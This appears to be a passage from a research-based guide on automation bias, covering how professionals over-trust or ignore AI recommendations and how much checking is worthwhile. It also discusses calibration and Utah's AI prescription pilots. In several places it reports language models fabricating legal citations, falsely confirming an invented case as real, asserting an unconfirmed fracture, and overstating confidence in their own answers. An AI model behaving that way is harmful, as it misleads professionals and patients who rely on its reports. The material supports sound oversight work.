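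Such a shift can affect a patient's treatment. One method of DNA testing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If the pathologist's first estimate of 20% was right, her revised estimate would let an unsuitable sample through, and the test might miss a mutation that affects the choice of drug. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI (7%), the participant's estimate moved from the correct side of the 25% line to the wrong side after a wrong recommendation. In 29 others, it moved to the correct side after a correct recommendation. The estimates still became more accurate on average, because many improved without crossing the line.

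The 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right, so the 7% is not the chance that a pathologist will accept a wrong recommendation. Some of the 38 changes may also be ordinary variation between two estimates made two weeks apart, because no one repeated the task without AI.

Recommendations can also draw attention away from whatever the system has not flagged. Troya and colleagues tracked the eyes of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. When software was marking possible polyps, the doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the bowel wall, and they mistook normal tissue for polyps more often. Two gastroenterologists cite this research in a letter that appeared alongside van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues' *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). They think that doctors with such software look for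 its markings instead of searching for polyps. A radiologist who relied on a bleed detector in the same way would be prone to omission errors. We can learn less about omission errors from recent experiments, because most of them show people a wrong answer and count how many accept it.

Finally, people may check less carefully because they feel that responsibility is shared. A doctor may assume that the manufacturer has tested the software, the hospital has approved it and a senior colleague will look at the case later. This explanation has the weakest evidence. MedPath's copy of the registration for a trial of doctors using ChatGPT lists diffusion of responsibility as a possible cause of automation bias, but the trial was not designed to test this cause separately. In a later aviation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss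 problems the computer had not reported. Each crew member may have left the checking to the other, or both may have trusted the computer.

### A trial with doctors trained to use AI

Qazi and colleagues ran the registered trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations were free of errors for half the doctors and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other half. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news digest.

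Three physicians scored the doctors' possible diagnoses, their evidence for and against each one, and their proposed next steps, without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

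These averages cover all six cases, although both groups had sound recommendations for three of them. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases where they appeared, they lowered them by about 28 points in each. But they may also have lowered scores in the other cases, because a doctor who noticed a mistake in the second case might have dismissed a correct recommendation in the fourth. The averages would include the effect of that under-reliance too.

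Because the researchers assigned doctors to the groups at random, the trial is good evidence that the errors caused the lower scores and that 20 hours of training did not prevent this. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training reduced the harm. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, raised trained doctors' scores by 7.6 points by showing them accuracy cues, so the way a recommendation is presented also affects how well doctors score.

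The trial also can't show whether the doctors would have done better without ChatGPT, because no group worked without recommendations, and the comparison group received error-free ones. An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, included a group without a language model. Among the 58 LLM-trained doctors who completed it, those with a language model scored 71.4% and those with only conventional sources scored 42.6%.

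The difference between that 42.6% and the 73.3% that Qazi and colleagues found is weak evidence that help with errors in half the cases is much better than none, because the cases or the marking may have differed. Doctors using a model that nobody had tampered with scored 71.4% in one trial and 84.9% in the other. A simulation described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* is more informative. Correct recommendations made its 223 health professionals much more accurate, but incorrect ones lowered their accuracy below baseline.

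Qazi and colleagues may have measured reasonable trust rather than automation bias. A misprint in a textbook would also lower doctors' scores, and we wouldn't call it bias to trust a textbook that is usually right. The doctors saw only six cases, so they had little chance to learn how often these recommendations were wrong. But they had the details of each case and had recently been taught to question this kind of output.

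### When outcomes contradict the system

A professional who uses a system for months might discover its mistakes by seeing what happens to her patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, which reports two online experiments with 223 physicians in total (not the 223 health professionals in the simulation). Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. In reality, the drug worked no better for the patients labelled highly sensitive than for the others.

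In the first experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to give the drug to patients labelled "high sensitivity" or "low sensitivity". In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave it to 89% of the high-sensitivity patients and 56% of the low-sensitivity patients. They then rated its effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both, but the physicians' average ratings were 69.5 for high sensitivity and 51 for low sensitivity.

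The physicians' decisions helped make the false labels look true. Because they treated more of the "high sensitivity" patients, about 65% of those patients would have recovered, against 48% of the others. A physician who compared the two rates would have found the difference the AI had led her to expect. To discover the mistake, she would have had to compare treated and untreated patients with the same label, but on average she had left only about three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated.

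The second experiment, with 118 other physicians, removed this complication. This time 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so treating more patients could not raise the recovery rate. The physicians still gave the drug to 78% of the "high sensitivity" patients and 37% of the "low sensitivity" patients. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating was zero for both. They had left about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, so they had a fair chance to see that these patients recovered just as often without the drug.

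Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental, and medical training teaches doctors to follow tested protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons justify the treatment decisions better than the ratings, because the physicians had seen all 60 outcomes before they rated the drug. The experiments don't show that doctors trust AI more than other sources, because no labels came from any other source. The same team had earlier found a similar pattern among members of the public, though in that work it had not explicitly described the labels as coming from AI.

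### Ignoring a recommendation that was right

Professionals can also do worse than the system because they make too little use of it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors a language model and others only conventional sources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 doctors in the trial, those with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors who submitted its answers unchanged would therefore have scored roughly 14 points higher than those who consulted it and wrote their own.

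In the earlier Pakistani trial, the doctors gained far more from the model, about 27.5 points after adjustment. The model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Their training may explain why they gained more than the doctors in the trial by Goh and colleagues, but they also had more room to improve, because the comparison group without a model scored only 42.6%.

We can't tell from the scores whether doctors saw the right answer and rejected it, or never asked a question that would have produced it. Researchers testing a model alone can give it the whole written case and a carefully prepared prompt, while a busy doctor may type in two symptoms. The scores also come from tidy written cases, so they don't prove that the model would outperform doctors examining patients. The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues gives more direct evidence of rejection,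 because participants were reluctant to accept estimates that contradicted their own, whether or not the AI was right.

Part of the explanation is that people give their own opinions extra weight. In research on advice in general, people move about 30% of the way towards another person's estimate, although moving halfway would often make them more accurate. The pathology participants moved further than that, so people may discount advice from software less than advice from other people. But people can lose confidence in software quickly. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed humans overall.

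Radiologists who use the bleed detector have plenty of such experiences, because most of its flags in the illustrative hospital are false. A radiologist who dismissed every flag would usually be right, so most days would seem to confirm her view, even though she would also be dismissing the flags on real bleeds.

Under-reliance is harder to notice afterwards than over-reliance. When a doctor follows a wrong recommendation, the record shows what misled her. But if she ignores a correct one and the patient does badly, the case may look like an ordinary missed diagnosis, especially if nobody recorded what the system recommended.

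### Who makes which mistake

Experience gives some protection against wrong recommendations. The best-known evidence is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using recommendations they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten recommendations were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the recommendation was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because nearly a third of the later recommendations were wrong, the study does not measure how often radiologists make such mistakes with a real product, but it shows that many years of practice were far from a complete defence in this experiment.

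Experience may also make people ignore good recommendations. On a scale where 1 means adopting the AI's estimate completely, the pathology study predicted that participants with over 15 years' experience would give it about 0.18 less weight than those with under five, other things being equal. This difference covers both correct and incorrect recommendations. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021) found that attending physicians, the most senior doctors in the study, were reluctant to accept an AI's list of possible diagnoses. A hospital that gives all the checking to its most senior staff may therefore catch more of a system's mistakes but lose some of its benefits.

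Pathology participants who had been confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt confident when using it relied on it more. Having the AI available also generally raised participants' confidence. A professional who feels sure of an answer after seeing a recommendation should ask herself whether she felt sure before seeing it.

Earlier studies disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely more or less on automation, and the results from Rosbach and colleagues are also mixed. They gave participants a ten-second countdown for half the images. With the countdown, the average weight participants gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Yet they abandoned a right answer for a wrong one as often with the countdown as without it, 19 times in 280. Their average error in those cases was larger under pressure, 27.8 percentage points against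 19.4, but with so few cases and so much variation this could easily be chance. The AI also seems to have made up for some of the accuracy that people lose when they hurry. A countdown may be a poor imitation of a long shift with a growing queue, which tires people as well as hurrying them.

The online workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Vinas and colleagues expected physicians who viewed AI favourably to follow the labels more, but found no significant effect. Their test had only 105 participants, so it was less able to detect a small effect than Beck and colleagues' experiment, which had survey answers from 1,230 workers. Vinas and colleagues also measured attitudes after the task, whereas Beck and colleagues measured them a week before it.

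The sceptics' advantage also depends on how often the system is wrong. Beck and colleagues scored each worker on seven recommendations, four of which were wrong, which favoured sceptics. Suppose a sceptic catches ten more of every 100 wrong recommendations than an enthusiast does, and rejects five more of every 100 right ones. If four in seven recommendations are wrong, the sceptic makes between three and four fewer mistakes per 100 recommendations than the enthusiast. If only 5% are wrong, she makes about four more. The sceptic may still be the better choice if accepting a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

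Difficulty increased both kinds of error. The online workers correctly handled 82% of the recommendations with mistyped digits and about 77% of those with a figure from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of those where they had to understand the reporting rules to see the error. For one confusing table, the recommendation was correct, but only 21% of workers recognised this. The experiment had no group without AI, so these workers might have found the same tables just as hard on their own. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports the same tendency in medicine, where people defer more to a system as its output becomes harder to verify, which is when professionals most need an independent check.

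Neither a bonus nor early experience of the system's mistakes made a clear difference to the online workers' performance, though managers might expect both to help. The bonus was only £0.75 for the most accurate 10%, and money can't help someone who doesn't understand the reporting rules. Workers whose first three recommendations were all wrong went on to perform much like those whose first three were all right. This seems to conflict with the research on people losing confidence in algorithms, but workers who didn't notice the early errors had no reason to become more suspicious.

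### Whether the skill of checking fades

A professional who can catch a system's mistakes today may lose that ability if the system does most of the work for years. The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose clinics had introduced software that marks possible polyps. The researchers compared how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 795 examinations from before the software was introduced and 648 from afterwards, all done without it.

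HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, reports that the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. A commentary published with the study, quoted by Scimex, called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

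The researchers are more cautious, and in their reply to the published letters they describe the study as a way of generating hypotheses. They did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The patients examined without AI in the second period may also have differed from the earlier ones in ways that age and sex do not capture. And the detection rate may have fallen because the doctors had grown used to the software's markings and searched less carefully without them, rather than because they had lost a skill. That might be easier to reverse.

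Van de Sande and colleagues object to the word "deskilling". They suggest that doctors with reliable software may spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and think it is harmful only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities its staff need when the software is absent or wrong. This is a fair point about colonoscopy with the software running, but it is less reassuring about the examinations in the study. If a doctor working without the software missed an adenoma, the patient gained nothing from the skills the doctor had developed elsewhere.

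A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using the software, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment, their improvement while using the software was statistically significant, but the difference between before and afterwards was not.

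The Norwegian results do not refute the Polish ones. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is close to the drop in Poland. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another study of colonoscopy software, calls that study's findings a "reassuring signal".

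All these colonoscopy figures measure how well doctors work without the software, not how well they notice its mistakes while using it. To find out whether the ability to notice mistakes declines with use, researchers could randomly assign some doctors to use a system for a year and others to work without it, then give both groups the same cases, some with wrong recommendations.

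## Deciding how much checking a recommendation needs

Checking takes time and does not always help. The online workers who checked greenhouse gas figures accepted some wrong ones and rejected some correct ones. A professional with a long queue has to decide which recommendations to check, and a short calculation can help her.

### The rule

Suppose a public agency uses an AI system that recommends whether to award grants to small businesses. An officer can accept each recommendation as it stands, or she can reread the application first. Her decision depends on five quantities:

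- p, the chance that the recommendation is wrong;
- d, the chance that her check catches the error if there is one;
- f, the chance that her check overturns a recommendation that was right;
- L, the loss from a wrong decision;
- c, the cost of the check.

If she accepts without checking, the agency loses p·L on average. If she checks, the decision can still go wrong in two ways. She may miss an error, which has probability p(1 − d), or she may overturn a correct recommendation, which has probability (1 − p)f. The average loss is then p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fL, plus the cost c. Subtracting this from p·L gives the net gain from checking:

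p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·L − c

She should therefore check when p·d·L is greater than (1 − p)·f·L + c, that is, when the losses the check prevents exceed the losses it causes plus its cost.

Suppose that 5% of recommendations are wrong, the officer catches 60% of the errors when she checks, a wrong decision costs $20,000, and each check costs $200 in staff time. If she never overturns a correct recommendation, each check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × $20,000 = $600, or $400 after subtracting the cost of her time.

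Now suppose she overturns 3% of the correct recommendations. Because 95% of the recommendations are correct, these mistakes cost an average of 0.95 × 0.03 × $20,000 = $570 per application. The check then prevents only $30 more in losses than it causes. Since it costs $200, the agency loses an average of $170 per check.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of workers who can check an AI's output. In the model, the benefit of checking depends on the chance of an AI error, the chance of detecting it, the stakes and the worker's chance of getting the task right on a second attempt. The model subtracts the burden of checking and redoing the work, but it has no term for overturning a right answer. It would therefore overstate the value of checking if applied to the officer.

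### When the checker is weaker than the system

With these figures, the officer's checks reduce the share of wrong decisions only from 5% to 4.85%. If the supplier then improves the system so that only 2% of its recommendations are wrong, and she checks as before, her checks raise the share of wrong decisions from 2% to 3.7%. They would then do harm even if they took no time or money. An agency that buys a better system may therefore need to improve its checks or do fewer of them.

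One remedy is a second reader. Suppose the officer must now get a senior colleague's agreement before overturning a recommendation, and the colleague's time costs $500 a case. The colleague upholds most of the officer's sound objections and rejects most of the mistaken ones. Together they catch 55% of the errors and overturn 0.5% of the correct recommendations. The officer disagrees with 5.85% of recommendations, so the second reader adds about $29 to the average cost of a check.

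| Average per application | Officer alone, f = 0 | Officer alone, f = 3% | Officer and second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented | $600 | $600 | $550 |
| Loss caused | $0 | $570 | $95 |
| Cost of checking | $200 | $200 | $229 |
| Net gain | $400 | −$170 | $226 |

The second reader misses a few errors that the officer had caught, but prevents far more. This holds only if the second reader judges the case independently, since one who always backs the officer adds work without preventing any mistakes.

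The officer may not need help with every disagreement. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses a low-effort check that scores an answer, after which a decision-maker can accept the answer, reject it or request a stronger check. The best policy minimises the number of strong checks plus penalties for accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. For the officer, this could mean correcting an obvious slip herself, such as a company number that belongs to another firm, and sending on only the cases where she has real doubts. This works only if she tends to have doubts about the cases she would get wrong, which the agency could test on old applications.

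A check is also wasted if its result couldn't change what the professional does. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves this for software agents that can act, hold back or run an imperfect check first. If acting would still be the better choice after a bad result, or holding back after a good one, the agent should skip the check. Likewise, if the emergency physician with the 70-year-old patient would call the neurosurgeon whatever she thought she saw on the scan, she shouldn't delay the call to study it. The radiologist's reading, however, could change whether the patient gets drugs to reverse his blood thinners.

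The two kinds of wrong decision often do different amounts of harm, in which case the rule needs a separate L for each. In the hospital example, only about 0.2% of the scans that the detector clears show a bleed. Suppose that missing a bleed costs $1,000,000, a false alarm costs $2,000 in needless follow-up, and reading a scan costs $50. A radiologist who catches 95% of the missed bleeds and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other scans prevents about $1,900 of loss per scan and causes about $40, so reading the cleared scans is clearly worthwhile. If the hospital had used $1,000,000 as the loss for both errors, the formula would have favored leaving those scans unread.

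### Estimating the chance of error

The natural starting point for p is how often the system has been wrong in similar cases. This is the false discovery rate for a positive finding and the false omission rate for a negative one. In the illustrative hospital, p is therefore 73% for a flag and 0.2% for a clearance.

Missing information is often the most useful sign that a case is riskier than average. Suppose the agency reviews 800 past recommendations and finds that 40, or 5%, were wrong. In 100 of the 800 applications the firm's tax return was missing, and 15 of those recommendations were wrong. Among the other 700, only 25 were wrong, or 3.6%. To see which group deserves a check, the officer can rearrange the rule to find the value of p at which checking breaks even:

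p = (f + c/L) ÷ (d + f)

With f at 3% and no second reader, the break-even point is 0.04 ÷ 0.63, or about 6.3%. The error rate for applications without a tax return is well above that, and the rate for the others is below it. Checking all 800 applications would lose the agency $136,000, while checking only the 100 without a return would gain it $109,000, if the officer is equally good at checking both groups. Fifteen errors in 100 cases is a rough estimate, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 23%, but she should check those applications at either end of that range. An estimate of p only has to be good enough to show which side of the break-even point a case is on.

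More information does not always make a recommendation safer. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026) describes a language model that was given a patient's age and medical history along with a radiology report. The history made a rib fracture plausible, and the model's output stated that the patient had one, although the report had not confirmed it.

Other signs come from the case itself. The patient may belong to a group for which the system is known to do badly, such as people who have had brain surgery, or the application may come from a type of business that did not exist when the supplier collected its data. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes a method for checking large numbers of AI-produced research results that sends a person the claims on which tools disagree, claims that can be read in more than one way, and claims whose tests were inconclusive.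 A law firm could similarly run a question through two research tools and read most closely where their answers differ. If there are no records for an unusual kind of case, the professional can ask how high p would have to be to justify a check, and if the answer is 1%, she should usually check.

A lawyer who looks up each citation will catch almost every nonexistent case and almost never reject a real one, so d is close to 100% and f is close to zero. At $300 an hour, a one-minute check costs her $5. If 6.57% of citations are false, as Liu and colleagues found with GPT-5.1, the check is worth making whenever a false citation would cost more than about $76, and fines alone have run to thousands of dollars.

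### Why the system's own confidence may mislead

Many systems report a confidence level with their answers. A professional can calculate p from it only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. When a calibrated language model reports 95% confidence, about 95% of such answers are correct, so p is about 5%.

Language models have often failed this test in medicine. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* (2025) gave four systems 237 exam questions and asked them to rate their confidence. GPT-4o rated its confidence at 8 or higher for 165 of its 166 correct answers, but also for 67 of its 71 wrong ones. Seeing a high rating should therefore have lowered a nurse's estimate of the chance of an error only from 30% to 29%. Low ratings would have been much more informative, since four of the five answers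 with one were wrong, but they were rare.

*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found that models' stated certainty on radiology reports had a correlation of at most 0.124 with their accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Grok gave its maximum certainty rating to 69% of its answers. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) found that every model it tested tended to be overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was under 10 percentage points for GPT-4o and over 40 for the much smaller Phi-3-Mini. The models' internal probabilities for the words of their answers were a better guide to accuracy than their stated confidence, but most professionals never see those probabilities.

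These are older models, and some later ones do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1, a wrong one counts as 0, and lower scores are better. Someone who guessed among four options and stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. But five of the 15 models scored worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models at the time. A buyer can't assume that a newer version will be better calibrated, and a supplier may use a small, cheap model in its product while advertising the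 results of a large one.

Part of the problem may be that models favour answers that appear to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They presented the same answer either as the model's own reply or as the user's. When the models gave percentages, they were on average 18 points more confident in the answers presented as their own. The gap was 35 points for one model and under two for another. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence. A professional could try this by pasting an answer into a new conversation and asking how likely it is to be right. She would get a somewhat better estimate of p, but she would still be relying on a language model, as the lawyer in *Mata*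 did when he asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real and was told that it was.

Poorly calibrated confidence can still help a professional decide what to check first. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving, and state a probability for each. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3%. Yet it solved 23.5% of the problems to which it had given at least 75%, compared with 7.1% of the rest. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time. The model made these forecasts before starting work, and they may be harder to get right than confidence in a finished answer. It also chose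 the problems itself, so it may have selected those it was most wrong about.

*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains how a workplace can turn stated confidence into a usable p with pilot cases for which people have established the right answer. The pilot shows how often the system reports a given level of confidence when it is right and how often when it is wrong, and Bayes' rule then gives the chance of an error at that level. Suppose the system was right in 180 of 200 pilot cases, and claimed at least 95% confidence in 135 of its right answers and 10 of its wrong ones. Of those 145 highly confident answers, 10 were wrong, so p for such an answer is about 7%. Of the other 55, 10 were also wrong, so p for those is about 18%. The officer can use these figures in the rule whatever number the system displays.

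### Checking a sample

When p is low and errors do little harm, an agency following the rule will often have no reason to check every case. But p can change after an update or when the applicants change, and an agency that has stopped checking would not notice. Checking a random sample keeps the estimate of p current.

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate reasonably consistent with a clean sample, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n. An agency can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3% after 100 cases without an error, or below about 0.6% after 500.

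The calculation assumes that the person checking the sample finds every error. If she finds only 60% of them, the limit rises to 5/n, or 5% after 100 clean cases. Finding a single error also raises the limit, to about 4.7/n. The calculation also requires a random sample. If staff choose cases that look suspicious, they will probably find more errors, but they can't use the result to estimate the error rate in the other cases. Most workplaces need both kinds of check, because a random sample measures the error rate but does little for the people whose cases it leaves out.

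### The Utah acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot that lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of physician review. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the stages, based on the company's announcement. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians check a 10% sample each month, along with every case involving a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the final sample as weekly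 rather than monthly.

The system can move to the next stage only if it reaches 95% agreement with physicians, has no serious adverse events, and gets the state's written approval. No serious events in the first 100 patients would put the rate of such events below about 3%, but that rate would apply to the system working with two physicians who could block its mistakes. The system first prescribes alone in the second stage, where no serious events in 500 patients would put the rate below about 0.6%. If 10,000 people later used the app, that could still mean up to 60 serious events. The real rate is probably far lower, since the app offers only topical treatments and excludes severe acne, but that judgment rests on what doctors already know about the drugs, because the pilot is too small to confirm it.

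The agreement target is loose by comparison, since a system with 25 disagreements among 500 patients would meet it. A physician who sees the system's choice before making her own may also agree too readily. And agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how often physicians agree with each other. For this reason, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to publish the rate of disagreement between the AI and its reviewers alongside a measured rate for human reviewers, according to its guidance for such pilots, *Regulatory Relief Process*. The two independent physicians in the first stage could supply the human rate.

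Utah has asked for more in a pilot that renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, that system needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000 before the company can move to random sampling. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, reports that in an earlier pilot for common medicines, physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Counting by class is sensible, because 250 good renewals of blood pressure tablets are little evidence about asthma inhalers. The office's page on that earlier pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that the company also grades each disagreement by its risk to the patient. The checks therefore estimate L as well as p in the rule.

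The lighter checks on acne treatment are easier to defend because the likely losses are small. The final stage will still miss many errors. If five of 1,000 prescriptions in a month are wrong, a random 10% sample has only about a 41% chance of including any of them. Reviewing every reported side effect should catch some of the rest, but not a prescription that fails to work.

### Where the rule should not decide

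The rule works with averages, so it handles rare disasters badly. Suppose a hospital fears that one recommendation in 10,000 would kill a patient. It would need about 30,000 cases without such an error to rule out a rate that high, and few hospitals will have that many for a single version of a system. Entering zero for p because nobody has seen a death would be a serious mistake. It is safer to use the upper limit from the sample, which is 0.6% after 500 cases without a fatal error, and to keep checking until better evidence lowers that limit.

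How much to check also depends on whose losses count. If only $5,000 of the $20,000 loss falls on the grant officer's own department, and she never overturns a correct recommendation, a check saves the department $150 and costs it $200. The department would skip the check, although its net benefit to everyone together is $400. Huang and colleagues show that workers can rationally check too little, without any bias or mistake about the AI, when the institution bears losses that they don't. L should therefore include the losses of patients, clients and applicants. Liability can push a company to count these losses too. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla Health bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the system's outputs.

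Whether a decision is reversible affects when to check the recommendation as well as how much. Reviewing an acne prescription a few days later is reasonable because the patient can stop using the cream. A review a few days after an operation, or after officials have taken a child from its parents, comes too late to prevent most of the harm. In such cases the check has to come first, and the professional should count any harm from waiting as part of c. If waiting is also dangerous, she can look for a smaller, reversible step.

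Professionals owe people some checks whatever the cost. Suppose a benefits agency is about to stop a household's £400 monthly rent support, with p at 5% and d at 60%. A check prevents an average loss of £12, so under the rule a £20 check would not be worth making. Part of the problem is the figure for L, since a family that misses a month's rent may lose much more than £400. But even with a better figure, where the law requires an official to consider the household's case, the agency could not use the calculation to skip that step. Likewise, a small expected fine doesn't excuse a lawyer from checking a citation. The rule can help the agency and the lawyer decide on checks beyond those they owe, such as asking a colleague to read the file as well.

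## Arranging the check so that it finds errors

The grant officer's checks lost her agency money because she caught only 60% of the errors and overturned 3% of the correct recommendations. Both figures depend partly on how the agency arranges the check. The agency could have her decide before she sees the recommendation, show her how reliable the recommendation is likely to be, give her reasons or sources to examine, or bring in a second reader. It has to judge each arrangement by how many more wrong recommendations people catch, how many correct ones they overturn, and how long the check takes.

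### Judging the case first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think about a case before they can accept an answer. Medicine used such steps long before AI, including checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps on AI recommendations. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

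| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing made people much more accurate when the AI was wrong, but they still did far worse than people who had no AI. It made almost no difference to overall accuracy. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the table implies that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer an independent first judgement to a short wait. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so employers are likely to get complaints.

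Judging a case before seeing the AI's opinion has done less well in a trial with doctors. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors a customised version of GPT-4 and a set of difficult written cases. One group used it from the start. The other group wrote down their own assessment, pasted it into the system with the case, and then read its opinion and a comparison of the two. Doctors who used the AI from the start scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors using conventional sources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who judged first scored 8.9 points lower than those who used the AI from the start (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

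This is probably because the system was good. On its own it scored higher than either group, though not significantly, and doctors who have committed to an answer may keep it when they should give it up. The researchers also planted no errors, so the trial mostly measured how well doctors used sound advice. Forcing protects people from a system's mistakes, but it also makes them lose some of the system's benefits, and they lose more as the system improves.

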